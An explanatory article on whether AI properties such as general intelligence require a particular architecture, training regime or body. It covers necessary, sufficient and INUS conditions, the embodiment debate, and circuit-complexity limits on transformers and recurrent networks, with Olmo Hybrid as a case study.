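# Whether an AI property requires one particular architecture, training regime or developmental pathway

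## What does it mean to say that an AI property requires a particular route?

A necessity claim about AI is a claim that no system has a given property unless it has a particular architecture, training or history. The property can be an ability, such as reasoning or learning a language, or something harder to measure, such as understanding or consciousness.

Such claims are common. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in an April 2026 lecture that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), his reason is that to act safely, a machine needs a world model, meaning a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. Investors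 have put over $1 billion into his company, AMI Labs, to build such systems. In a 2026 interview summarised in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that pure language models will not achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) unless engineers combine them with symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and variables like those in ordinary computer programs. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop about neuroscience and AI, that generally intelligent agents need embodiment, though embodiment may not be enough.

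These people could all be right, since a machine might need a world model, symbols and a body, or they could all be wrong. Much depends on what "need" means, because the same sentence can express a truth about what a word means, a theorem, an engineering estimate or a historical observation.

### Architecture, training regime and developmental pathway

The route by which a system comes to have a property has several parts, one of which is its architecture. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which compute their output through long chains of simple arithmetic using many adjustable numbers called parameters. The architecture is the fixed plan, set before training, of the model's parts, their connections and how information flows between them. Two architectures come up constantly, the transformer and the recurrent network. A transformer has attention layers, which let each position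 in a sequence draw directly on others, so the last word of a page can draw on the first without going through the words between. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries forward a memory of fixed size, so anything it keeps from the first word must survive every later step.

The training regime is the objective, data and learning method that set the parameters. Language models begin with pretraining, in which engineers train a network on massive amounts of text, adjusting its parameters to make it better at predicting the next word, or a missing one. A model before any further training is called a base model. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and the training method makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score can come from a game, an automatic check of an answer or people's stated preferences.

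The developmental pathway is the order and circumstances of learning, such as starting with simple material or learning through a body. Fellous and colleagues point out that biological learning runs on many time scales, from seconds to the millennia of evolution, whereas a language model has only two: a long and expensive pretraining, and then use, during which its parameters don't change. They ask whether language models should have a phase like early childhood.

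Someone who says that intelligence needs a body may mean that a machine needs sensors and limbs, which are part of its design, or that it needs the experience it gathers with them, which is part of its history. These are different parts of the route, and an experiment on one may not settle the other.

### Necessary, sufficient and neither

A supposedly required feature M is necessary for an AI property P if every system with P has M, and sufficient if every system with M has P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of a locked front door. Using the key is necessary to open the door in the normal way, but it is not sufficient if someone has also bolted the door from inside.

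One system that has P but lacks M refutes the claim that P requires M. Systems that lack both are much weaker evidence for the claim. A hundred of them might lack P because M is necessary, or because they share some other fault.

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that being a machine that builds and transforms structures of symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* reproduces their definitions. By "necessary" they meant that any system with general intelligence will prove "upon analysis" to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any such system of sufficient size can be organised to show general intelligence. The phrase "upon analysis" is loose. If a generous enough analysis can find symbols in any network that behaves intelligently,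 the necessity claim has no possible counterexample.

Many claims that sound like necessity claims only deny that some route is sufficient. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that nobody will get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". The title of *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) sounds like a necessity claim, but one of the paper's main conclusions is also about insufficiency, namely that no single architectural advance can produce AGI. Even if that is true, it leaves open what would produce it. LeCun and Marcus agree that language models alone will fail, but they disagree about the alternative. Scientific American reports LeCun's opinion that neurosymbolic approaches, which combine neural networks with symbols, are "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that adding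 a hand-crafted symbolic element is probably a mistake. So even if one route fails, its failure is weak support for any particular replacement.

Most of what researchers learn about training recipes fits neither definition. It fits an in-between case that the philosopher J. L. Mackie described in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). Suppose experts conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, since the house would not have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient, and other sets would also have been sufficient. Mackie called this an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.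 "Necessary" here means "non-redundant", which is a less confusing term. *Causal minimality in the boolean approach to causal inference* states the exact requirement, which is that no smaller selection from the set would be sufficient.

In symbols, A is an INUS condition of P when

(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X suffices alone. X stands for the rest of the set that contains A, and Y for all the other sets that would do. As the University of Idaho's *INUS Analysis of Causation* notes, there must be something in Y; otherwise A and X together would be the only way to get P. Mackie adds a complication. If every set in Y also happens to contain A, then A is necessary after all. An argument over whether A is necessary is therefore an argument about Y, the recipes other than the one under study, and about whether any of them leaves A out.

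A recipe for training a language model is a good candidate for this treatment. It combines an architecture, a body of text, an objective and a quantity of computation. None of these yields the ability alone, and the whole recipe does. That makes each non-redundant ingredient what Mackie calls "at least" an INUS condition. Whether it is more than that, the recipe's success cannot show. (Later philosophers have attacked Mackie's idea as a definition of causation. *Reductive INUS theory* argues that even its strictest recent version cannot always pick out a unique causal structure from regularities. The idea still works as a way of sorting claims.)

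Suppose a system can solve a certain kind of puzzle if it combines attention with training on a large collection of web text, or recurrent memory with training on a graded set of exercises, but not otherwise. One laboratory builds a system of the first kind. Its researchers find that the ability disappears when they remove attention and returns when they restore it, so they conclude that the ability requires attention. They are mistaken, because a second laboratory's system solves the same puzzles with recurrent memory and graded exercises, and has never contained attention.

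The first laboratory's experiment correctly showed that its system depends on attention. But removing a component from that system tests only one disjunct of the formula, so the result doesn't show whether the other could also produce the property. The test can also make a component look irrelevant when it is part of a sufficient route. In a system with all four ingredients, removing A would change nothing, because C and D would still produce the property. Mechanistic Validity's *A10 — Regularity / INUS Conditions* applies the same reasoning to transformers that contain backup circuits.

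In this example, having "A or C" is necessary, because every system that solves the puzzles has one or the other. If attention and recurrent memory share a broader feature, such as carrying information from earlier in the text to later, that feature is necessary even though neither mechanism is. Blake Richards, in a statement that Fellous and colleagues print, compares brains and AI systems to birds and aeroplanes, which must all contend with lift. Aeroplanes generate lift without feathers, so feathers aren't necessary for flight even though lift is. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different mechanisms can produce the same kind of state or capacity.

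Mackie also noticed that causal questions assume an unstated background, which he called the causal field. "What causes influenza?" can mean what distinguishes people who get it from people who don't, or why only some people exposed to the virus fall ill. Claims about requirements also depend on a background. "Among transformers that learned from web text, P requires A" may be true while "P requires A" is false, and writers often drop the qualifying phrase.

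### Four strengths of "requires"

The definition of a necessary condition contains the word "every", so the meaning of a necessity claim depends on which systems "every" covers. A serious claim that an AI property requires a particular route covers possible systems as well as existing ones, and such claims differ in how wide a range of possible systems they cover. The textbook reading of "if P then M" is too weak to express this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that reading makes the conditional false only when P is true and M is false, so any truth is a necessary condition of anything whatever. For example, the sun's being made of gas becomes a necessary condition of elephants' having four legs.

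The strongest requirements are true by definition, and the next strongest can be proved mathematically. Suppose a machine reads a string of binary digits once and must then repeat it from memory. With 1,000 on-off memory cells, it has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible states, but there are 2<sup>1001</sup> strings of 1,001 digits. At least two strings must leave the memory in the same state, so the machine will get at least one of them wrong, however it was trained.

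Other requirements hold only because resources are limited. A machine could in principle hold a conversation by looking up a stored reply to every possible message. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so nobody could build such a table even though it is mathematically possible. In the weakest sense, saying that P requires a route means only that nobody has got P any other way so far.

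| What "requires" means | Systems that "every" covers | Example | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True by definition | All conceivable systems | In-context learning means picking up a new task from examples in the prompt with no change to the parameters, so it requires parameters that stay fixed meanwhile | Only a change of definition |
| Provably impossible otherwise | All systems that fit the proof's assumptions | Repeating any string of 1,001 binary digits from memory requires more than 1,000 on-off memory cells | An error in the proof, or a system outside its assumptions |
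| Impossible within stated data, computation or time | All systems that someone could build within those limits | Replying sensibly to any 100-word message requires some way of generalising beyond stored replies | A cheaper method or a bigger budget |
| Not yet achieved any other way | Systems that exist | General intelligence requires a body, as far as the undisputed cases go (Fellous and colleagues) | The first counterexample |

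A requirement that holds only because resources are limited can matter more to an engineer than one that holds in principle, but the two are easy to confuse. Ma and Narayanan (2026) distinguish them in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They respond to the objection that digital environments carry too little information to stand in for the physical world by calling this "a practical constraint, not a theoretical one". They concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent simulated environment is so hard to create. On their view, embodiment may well be the easiest route, but it is not the only possible one.

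People can move from observing that every known system with P has M to claiming that a system without M cannot have P, without noticing the gap. They first infer that M is part of what makes P possible. This is a reasonable guess, and if it holds, M is at least an INUS condition for P (a necessary part of one sufficient set of conditions, though other sets may also suffice). The further claim that P is impossible without M needs a reason why no set of conditions lacking M would work, and the list of known systems does not provide one.

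The case for embodiment in *NeuroAI and Beyond* comes close to this pattern. Fellous and colleagues call humans and animals "proofs by existence" that embodiment may play a crucial role in general intelligence. They note that the only agreed-upon examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that there is an evolutionary continuity between the behaviour of octopuses or chimpanzees and our own. From this they hypothesize that embodiment is necessary. But an existence proof can only establish that a body, together with everything else an animal has, is enough for intelligence. Ma and Narayanan reject the inference, arguing that intelligence may not require being an embodied organism even if all existing intelligent agents are. Evolution works on living bodies, so it would not have produced a bodiless agent even if one could be intelligent. By the same reasoning, these animals would also support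 the claim that intelligence requires cells.

Ma and Narayanan imagine a language agent that runs on a server, keeps its memory in files, writes its own tools and tries to earn money on the internet, with a cooperative human to carry out its requests. They argue that such an agent, "if implemented optimally", could complete arbitrarily complex tasks on a par with its human partner. This is not a counterexample either, since it shows at most that the idea is coherent. Someone who thinks bodies are necessary will deny that the agent could do what they describe.

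"Not yet" claims can stop being true. In the same workshop report, MIT neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko recalls that language models such as GPT-2 and its successors reached human-level performance on diverse language tasks, including some that people had long argued only humans could solve.

### When the definition already contains the answer

The speaker may already include M in the meaning of P, which is worth checking before looking for evidence on whether P requires M. One way to check is to describe P without mentioning M, then ask the speaker whether a system that fits the description but lacks M would have P. If the speaker would say no whatever the system does, the requirement is true by definition and experiments cannot test it.

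*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) ranks systems by their architectural components and holds that the top level, with five such components, is necessary for "True Intelligence". A system without them "is not a candidate", so no feat by a system with a different architecture could count against the requirement. The paper also observes that the systems meeting more of its conditions can do less. A requirement of this kind is legitimate as long as nobody cites it as a discovery about what machines can do.

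Both sides of the embodiment dispute use problematic definitions of intelligence. Fellous and colleagues broaden it to mean adaptive behaviour that lets "an organism" learn, survive and reproduce, and organisms have bodies. Ma and Narayanan define it as having motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causality and the ability to learn from experience. None of these mentions a body, so their conclusion that intelligence does not require one depends heavily on their definition. They allow that physical intuition might need embodiment, but reply that intelligence does not require physical intuition. They acknowledge that other readings of their terms could lead to other conclusions.

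M can be as ambiguous as P. Fellous and colleagues count a physical, biological or simulated system as embodied if it senses and acts on its environment, while Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. If everyone agreed that a simulated robot in a simulated house was generally intelligent, it would be a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires a body under Ma and Narayanan's definition, but just another embodied agent under Fellous and colleagues'. Some of this disagreement would disappear if the two groups defined embodiment the same way.

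The meaning of "general intelligence" has changed. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who also contributed to the workshop report, writes that in the 2000s AGI meant a machine with human-like generality, while by the 2020s it meant highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. He thinks human-like AI requires continual learning and some form of embodiment, but he does not set these requirements for systems that only do the work. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) similarly argues that understanding human intelligence means taking embodiment into account, but that the notion of intelligence in general should not be tied to a particular embodiment.

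A property's definition can properly include a history. On a standard philosophical account, Penelope remembers giving a lecture only if she gave it and that past episode plays a suitable causal role in her recalling it now. A perfect copy of Penelope, assembled this morning, could describe the lecture just as well but would not remember it. Someone who defines "learning from experience" in this way can correctly say that it requires a past, but it doesn't follow that a machine without that past couldn't give the same answers.

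What counts as evidence depends on the kind of property. Some properties are matters of behaviour, which is how Turing (1950) approached thinking in *Computing machinery and intelligence*. He declined to define "think" by common usage and instead asked how a machine would do in an imitation game. To be a counterexample for a behavioural property, a system only has to show the behaviour, and its inner workings do not matter.

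Other properties concern internal structure. LeCun's world model is a predictor that a planner can use. Good behaviour is at best indirect evidence that a system contains one, since a large enough set of habits might produce the same actions. Researchers therefore have to examine the system's internals, and to agree beforehand on what would count as finding a world model there.

The question is harder still when P is feeling pain, or being conscious at all. A machine's performance does not settle whether it has P, and neither does a diagram of its parts unless one already accepts a theory connecting such parts with experience. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a machine is a counterexample. Fellous and colleagues face a milder form of this difficulty when they suggest that embodiment may be the key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence,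 which they think language models may already be showing, to "actual" general intelligence. Tests could detect a difference in what a system can do, but if there is no such difference, they need to explain what else "actual" means.

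## How can a requirement be proved mathematically?

A mathematician can prove a requirement by elimination, first defining a class of systems and then showing that no system in the class can do some task. Any system that does the task must therefore lie outside the class. The argument about the machine with 1,000 on-off memory cells had this form, and theorists have argued in a similar way that a capable agent must contain a model of its world. Unlike an experiment, such a proof covers systems that nobody has built yet.

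The proof shows only that success needs something the class lacks. Several different things might supply it, and the proof doesn't establish which one is required. The proof also holds only for the class and task as the mathematician defined them, so anyone who applies it to a real AI system has to show that the system belongs to the class and that the real task is the one in the theorem.

### One layer and exclusive-or

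The perceptron is a simple kind of neural network from the 1950s. In its smallest form it is a single unit, which multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, it outputs 1 exactly when

w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> > t

The exclusive-or function takes two binary inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A perceptron that computes it has to satisfy four inequalities, one for each pair of inputs.

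| x<sub>1</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | Correct output | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w<sub>1</sub> > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w<sub>2</sub> > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> ≤ t |

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t ≥ t, so w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> > t, which contradicts the last row. Therefore no choice of weights and threshold works. Training a perceptron only sets these values, so no data set or learning method can help.

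A network with an extra layer can compute exclusive-or. Let one unit fire when x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> > 0.5 (at least one input is on) and another when x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> > 1.5 (both are on). A third unit then computes exclusive-or by subtracting the second unit's output from the first's and firing when the result exceeds 0.5. The extra layer isn't necessary, though. If an engineer supplies the product x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> as a third input, a single unit can compute exclusive-or by testing whether x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 2x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> > 0.5. So the proof establishes that exclusive-or requires something more than a single unit with the two raw inputs, but it doesn't establish what must be added.

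Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) proved much more general results about machines that classify images made of points. In these machines, each of many detectors can compute any function of the points it receives, and a final unit takes a weighted vote of their outputs. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector receives every point in the image. Exclusive-or is the case with two points. They also proved that if each detector receives at most a fixed number of points, no such machine can tell whether a figure is connected in images of every size.

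Many readers took *Perceptrons* to show that neural networks in general were a dead end, and historians often partly blame the book for the field's decline in the 1970s, though they disagree about how much it contributed. The theorems did not cover networks with several trained layers. Minsky and Papert knew that such networks could compute more, but offered only an intuitive judgement that extending the perceptron in this way would be sterile. In the 1980s, researchers trained networks with intermediate layers to compute exclusive-or, among many other things. The theorems still hold, but people had treated a guess about multilayer networks as if it were part of the proof.

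### A fixed memory and copying

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a machine with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens reads any sequence of 1,000 tokens once and must then repeat it. As in the example with 1,000 memory cells, the machine needs at least one memory state for every possible sequence. There are 50,000<sup>1000</sup> sequences, and a memory of b bits has 2<sup>b</sup> states, so b must be at least

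1,000 × log<sub>2</sub>(50,000) ≈ 1,000 × 15.61 = 15,610 bits,

or just under two kilobytes.

A recurrent network has a fixed amount of memory, so this proof applies to it when the text is long enough. The proof doesn't apply to a transformer, because a transformer keeps a record of every token it has read, and its memory grows with the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a model of the size trained for the paper, a standard attention layer needs 512 mebibytes to store its record of a 32,000-token text, while one of the paper's recurrent layers needs about one mebibyte.

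The counting argument doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture or on how the machine is trained, but it does depend on the word "any", which includes unpredictable text. Ordinary text is predictable, so it can be stored in less space. Merrill and colleagues' model has an average prediction loss of about 2.14 nats, or 3.1 bits, per token, so a coding scheme based on its predictions could store a typical passage of 1,000 tokens in about 3,100 bits. A machine could also avoid the bound by reading the text a second time or by writing it to an external file.

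The bound is also very loose in practice. One of those recurrent layers has a memory of almost nine million bits, so counting alone would let it copy more than 560,000 arbitrary tokens, but trained recurrent networks have trouble long before that. Merrill and colleagues gave small models a list of random binary digits and asked for the digit at one position. Their recurrent network answered correctly 83% of the time with 64 digits and 68% with 128, where guessing would score 50%. They say this matches what theory predicts for a memory of bounded size. Accuracy did fall as the list grew, but 128 binary digits fit in 128 bits, and even a small recurrent network of this kind has far more memory than that. The theorem explains why such a network must fail eventually, but failure this early must have had to do with how the network had learned to use its memory.

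### Fixed depth and the shell game

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions at once, which makes training fast but limits how many steps can be done in sequence. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that theorists therefore compare transformers with Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates that also compute in parallel stages.

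The comparison uses two classes of problems, TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup>. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) defines both. A problem is in TC<sup>0</sup> if circuits can solve it with the same number of layers however long the input is, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The gates can include majority gates, which take any number of inputs and check whether more than half of them are on. Even multiplication, division and sorting are in TC<sup>0</sup>. NC<sup>1</sup> lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds only a constant number of layers, but each gate may read only a few inputs. Every problem in TC<sup>0</sup> is also in NC<sup>1</sup>. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems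 in NC<sup>1</sup> are not in TC<sup>0</sup>, but nobody has proved it.

If the two classes differ, the shell game is in NC<sup>1</sup> but not in TC<sup>0</sup>. Five objects start in known places, somebody reads out a list of swaps, and the player has to say where the objects end up. With only two objects this is easy, because the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd, and majority gates are good at counting. (This is parity, the extension of exclusive-or to any number of inputs.) With five objects the order of the swaps matters, and nobody knows a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size that solves the problem. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the problem is NC<sup>1</sup>-complete, meaning that every other problem in NC<sup>1</sup> can be translated into it in a simple way. A TC<sup>0</sup> solution to the shell game would therefore put all of NC<sup>1</sup>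 inside TC<sup>0</sup>.

Theorists have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> if it has to answer immediately. So if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, no such transformer can play the shell game for lists of every length. This matters to people who build language models because the same problem comes up in useful work. For example, to predict the output of a program containing the line "a, c = c, a", which swaps the values of two variables, a model has to keep track of those values. Theorists call this kind of task state tracking.

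Unlike the perceptron and copying proofs, this one is conditional. It assumes that TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are different, which no one has proved.

The proof also needs an assumption about precision, meaning how many binary digits the transformer uses for each number. Merrill and colleagues assume that this count grows with the logarithm of the input length. They add that the limits carry over to transformers with a fixed count, and that the result for transformers still holds if the count grows much faster. But precision can change which tasks are impossible. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that receive blank filler symbols after their input, which give them room for extra parallel work. With growing precision, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. With fixed precision, they can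 solve exactly those in a smaller class, AC<sup>0</sup>, whose circuits have no majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC<sup>0</sup> circuits cannot compute parity. So even the two-object shell game is provably impossible at fixed precision, without relying on a conjecture, but it is possible at slightly higher precision. Svete and colleagues found that other modelling choices, including the width of the network and the exact form of attention, made no such difference.

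### Ways round the depth limit

The theorem covers transformers that must answer immediately. It does not cover a model that writes out intermediate results before answering, a practice called chain of thought, because each token the model writes involves another pass through all its layers, and later passes can read what earlier ones wrote. In the shell game, such a model can write down the arrangement after every swap, so each step only requires looking up the latest arrangement and the next swap. Huang and colleagues cite proofs that a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough for NC<sup>1</sup>-complete problems, and that with polynomially many steps even a two-layer transformer can compute anything polynomial-size circuits can.

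A few written steps are not enough. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, use an earlier result that a transformer is still confined to TC<sup>0</sup> if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. At that rate, an input of a thousand swaps would allow only a small multiple of ten written steps.

A network can also avoid this problem if its number of layers grows with the length of the input. It can combine consecutive swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, rather than apply the swaps one by one. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) reports a proof that depth growing with the logarithm of the input length is both necessary and sufficient for a broad family of such problems.

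A looped transformer gets the extra depth without extra parameters by sending its output back through the same layers. Xu and Sato compare looping with chain of thought by drawing a computation as a diagram that links each operation to the results it depends on. Looping needs as many rounds as the longest chain of dependent operations, whereas chain of thought needs about as many steps as there are operations. For 1,000 swaps, that means roughly ten rounds against 1,000 written steps, although the looped model in their construction has to be large enough to hold the whole computation at once. Chain of thought has the advantage that a model can choose its tokens at random, which lets it estimate the answers to some counting problems that would be intractable to calculate exactly. Mozer and colleagues point out that looping a fixed number of times only postpones the failure, since each new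 state still has to sit in a later layer than the one before.

Recurrence gets round the limit by updating a memory after every swap, but not every recurrent network can do this. Merrill and colleagues note that S4 and Mamba, two earlier designs that process text efficiently, are as confined to TC<sup>0</sup> as transformers are. The design they use, Gated DeltaNet, changes its memory at each step by multiplying it by a matrix. In the original version this matrix is, apart from a decay factor, I − βkk<sup>T</sup>, where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a vector of length 1 that depends on the current token, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Take k = (1, −1)/√2 and let β approach 1. The matrix becomes

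½ × [1 1; 1 1],

which replaces two stored values with their average and so loses track of which was which. Merrill and colleagues use I − 2βkk<sup>T</sup> instead. With the same k and β, this becomes

[0 1; 1 0],

which swaps the two values. That factor of 2 is enough to let the network play the shell game. "Recurrence" is therefore too broad a description of what this way out needs.

Written steps, growing depth, growing numbers of loops and certain kinds of recurrence are different mechanisms, but they all give the network more sequential computation as the input gets longer. If the conjecture is true, state tracking over unlimited inputs requires either this or a network whose size grows faster than any polynomial, but it doesn't require any particular one of these mechanisms. Mozer and colleagues say that a recurrent model is necessary to express arbitrary changes of state. They also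 call chain of thought a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically, such as deciding whether "bank" means a riverbank or a place with a cash machine. They object that written reasoning wastes computation and memory and that people don't work this way. These may be good reasons to build recurrent models, but they don't show that a model that writes its steps down will get the answer wrong.

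### Olmo Hybrid

Attention is good at looking things up and recurrence at following changes, so engineers have built hybrid models with both kinds of layer. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can do a task that neither kind of layer can do alone. In this task, a program stores a long list of binary digits and five variables that each hold a position in the list. The program swaps the variables' values many times, and the model must then output the digit at the position that the first variable holds. A transformer fails because it can't follow the swaps (if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ), and a recurrent network fails because it can't store a long enough list. A hybrid can follow the swaps with its recurrent layers and look up the digit with attention.

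They then trained small models of each kind on such programs. When the task was only to follow swaps, the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of swaps grew, while the recurrent network and the hybrid stayed close to perfect. On the combined task, only the hybrid stayed close to perfect. Without the factor of 2, accuracy was near chance, as the algebra suggests. The recurrent network scored 22% at following 128 swaps, where guessing among five values would score 20%, and the hybrid scored 57% on the combined task, where guessing would score 50%.

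The same researchers built a full-sized language model, Olmo Hybrid, to test whether any of this matters outside artificial tasks. They started from Olmo 3, a transformer with 6.8 billion parameters. Three quarters of its layers use sliding-window attention, in which each position draws only on a limited stretch of recent text. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent, so three recurrent layers come before each remaining attention layer. With a few adjustments, the new model has 7.0 billion parameters and trains about as fast as Olmo 3. They trained it on up to six trillion tokens, with nearly the same data and settings as Olmo 3.

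Olmo Hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same prediction loss on web text, and 49% fewer to reach the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After a further stage of training on selected data, it scored higher than Olmo 3 in all five areas of the main test suite, such as mathematics (61.2 against 59.8) and multiple-choice science questions (70.9 against 67.3). Results were mixed on tests not used to develop Olmo 3. Olmo Hybrid scored much higher on a harder version of MMLU (43.1 against 36.6) but almost the same on a coding test and a mathematics test.

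This is good evidence that the hybrid is a better design at this size, but weaker evidence that it is better because of what the theorems describe. Merrill and colleagues illustrate their theory with computer code, but after the main stage of training the hybrid was worse than Olmo 3 at code (17.1 against 19.6) and only caught up later. The largest gain they advertise is on a test of using long documents, where the hybrid scored 85.0 against Olmo 3's 70.9 at a length of about 64,000 tokens. Part of that gain comes from a different method of adapting the model to long texts. When both models used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9. Since the recurrent layers replaced attention layers with a short reach, some of the remaining gain may come simply from reaching further back.

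Merrill and colleagues say it isn't obvious why being able to follow swaps should improve answers to general-knowledge questions. They suggest that predicting text consists of many small tasks, and that a more expressive network can learn more of them from the same data. They describe this as a hypothesis for others to test.

Li and Merrill (2026) tested part of it in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*. They gave Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid the same passages and compared the probability each assigned to the correct next token. The hybrid's advantage was greatest on content words such as nouns and verbs, where it gave the correct token about 3.9% more probability on average, compared with 2.4% more on function words such as "the" and "of". The advantage almost disappeared when the next token continued a long phrase from earlier in the text, which attention can copy. It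 was also smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones.

Follow-up artificial tests placed 32 to 1,024 tokens between a clue and the answer. The hybrid did better than the transformer at choosing the right pronoun for a person described earlier and at recalling which of two things had a given attribute, but worse at closing brackets. In another comparison, of models with a billion parameters, a purely recurrent network and a transformer had about the same average loss in the later stages of training, but the recurrent network was clearly worse at continuing repeated phrases.

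The copying results fit the theory well. The pronoun and attribute tests fit it less well than Li and Merrill suggest, because no swaps or other changes follow the clue, so a transformer could in principle answer by looking back. If the hybrid still does better, the gap comes from what the two models learned, and the circuit theorem does not predict it.

### What a network can compute, what it learns and how long its inputs are

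The theorems about perceptrons, memory and depth concern expressivity, which is what an architecture can compute with some setting of its parameters. Learnability is whether training finds such a setting. If a proof shows that no setting works, it also rules out learning one. But even when a suitable setting is proved to exist, training may never find it. Mozer and colleagues make this point about the proof that logarithmic depth is enough for state tracking, which shows that someone could construct a solution but not that a network would learn it.

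Positive results about learning are harder to obtain, but Huang and colleagues obtained one for a transformer with a single layer and no information about token positions. They proved that ordinary gradient-based training, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, teaches this network to use chain of thought to solve state-tracking problems, including NC<sup>1</sup>-complete ones.

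How well the network handles problems longer than those it trained on depends on the structure of the task. When someone turns a six-position dial by some number of clicks, exactly one turn leads from any position to any other. For tasks like this, the network can handle much longer lists than it has seen. By contrast, when the task is to rearrange five objects, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move the object in first place to third. In tasks like this, irrelevant parts of the list take up some of the network's attention, and it can handle lists only a constant number of times longer than those in its training. Huang and colleagues proved that the network can do better by training on its own solutions, doubling the length of the problems at each stage. The same architecture, with the same written steps, can therefore succeed or fail at a given length depending on its training history.

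The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, which no real system receives. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that actual transformers have a maximum input length, such as 256,000 tokens. For any fixed maximum, some circuit of fixed size solves the shell game, so TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> put no strict limit on such a model. They describe how the difficulty grows as inputs get longer. If combining pairs of swaps took two layers per round, a transformer with 40 layers could follow about a million swaps, far more than would fit in its input. But the transformer that Merrill and colleagues trained failed on lists of no more than 128. As with the recurrent network that couldn't recall 128 digits, the theorem correctly predicts which architecture will have trouble with which task, but the trouble starts on inputs so short that the explanation has to involve learning.

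An engineer may reasonably conclude from this that a transformer is a poor choice for tracking long sequences of changes without writing out intermediate steps. To show that transformers cannot reason, one would need a proof about systems that are allowed to write out those steps.

### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn from data?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved something far more sweeping. They argue that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning is intractable, meaning possible in principle but so costly in computation that nobody could do it in practice. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether engineers choose attention, recurrence or anything else, because every route that relies on learning from data is closed.

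Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a perfect record of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, to find a program within a given length limit whose behaviour is approximately human. She only needs a non-negligible probability of finding a program that picks a humanly possible behaviour non-negligibly more often than random choice would. A quantity is non-negligible here if, as situations become more complex, it shrinks no faster than one divided by some fixed power of their complexity. The researchers reason that whatever is intractable for Dr. Ingenia is at least as hard for real engineers, who have messier data and fewer methods.

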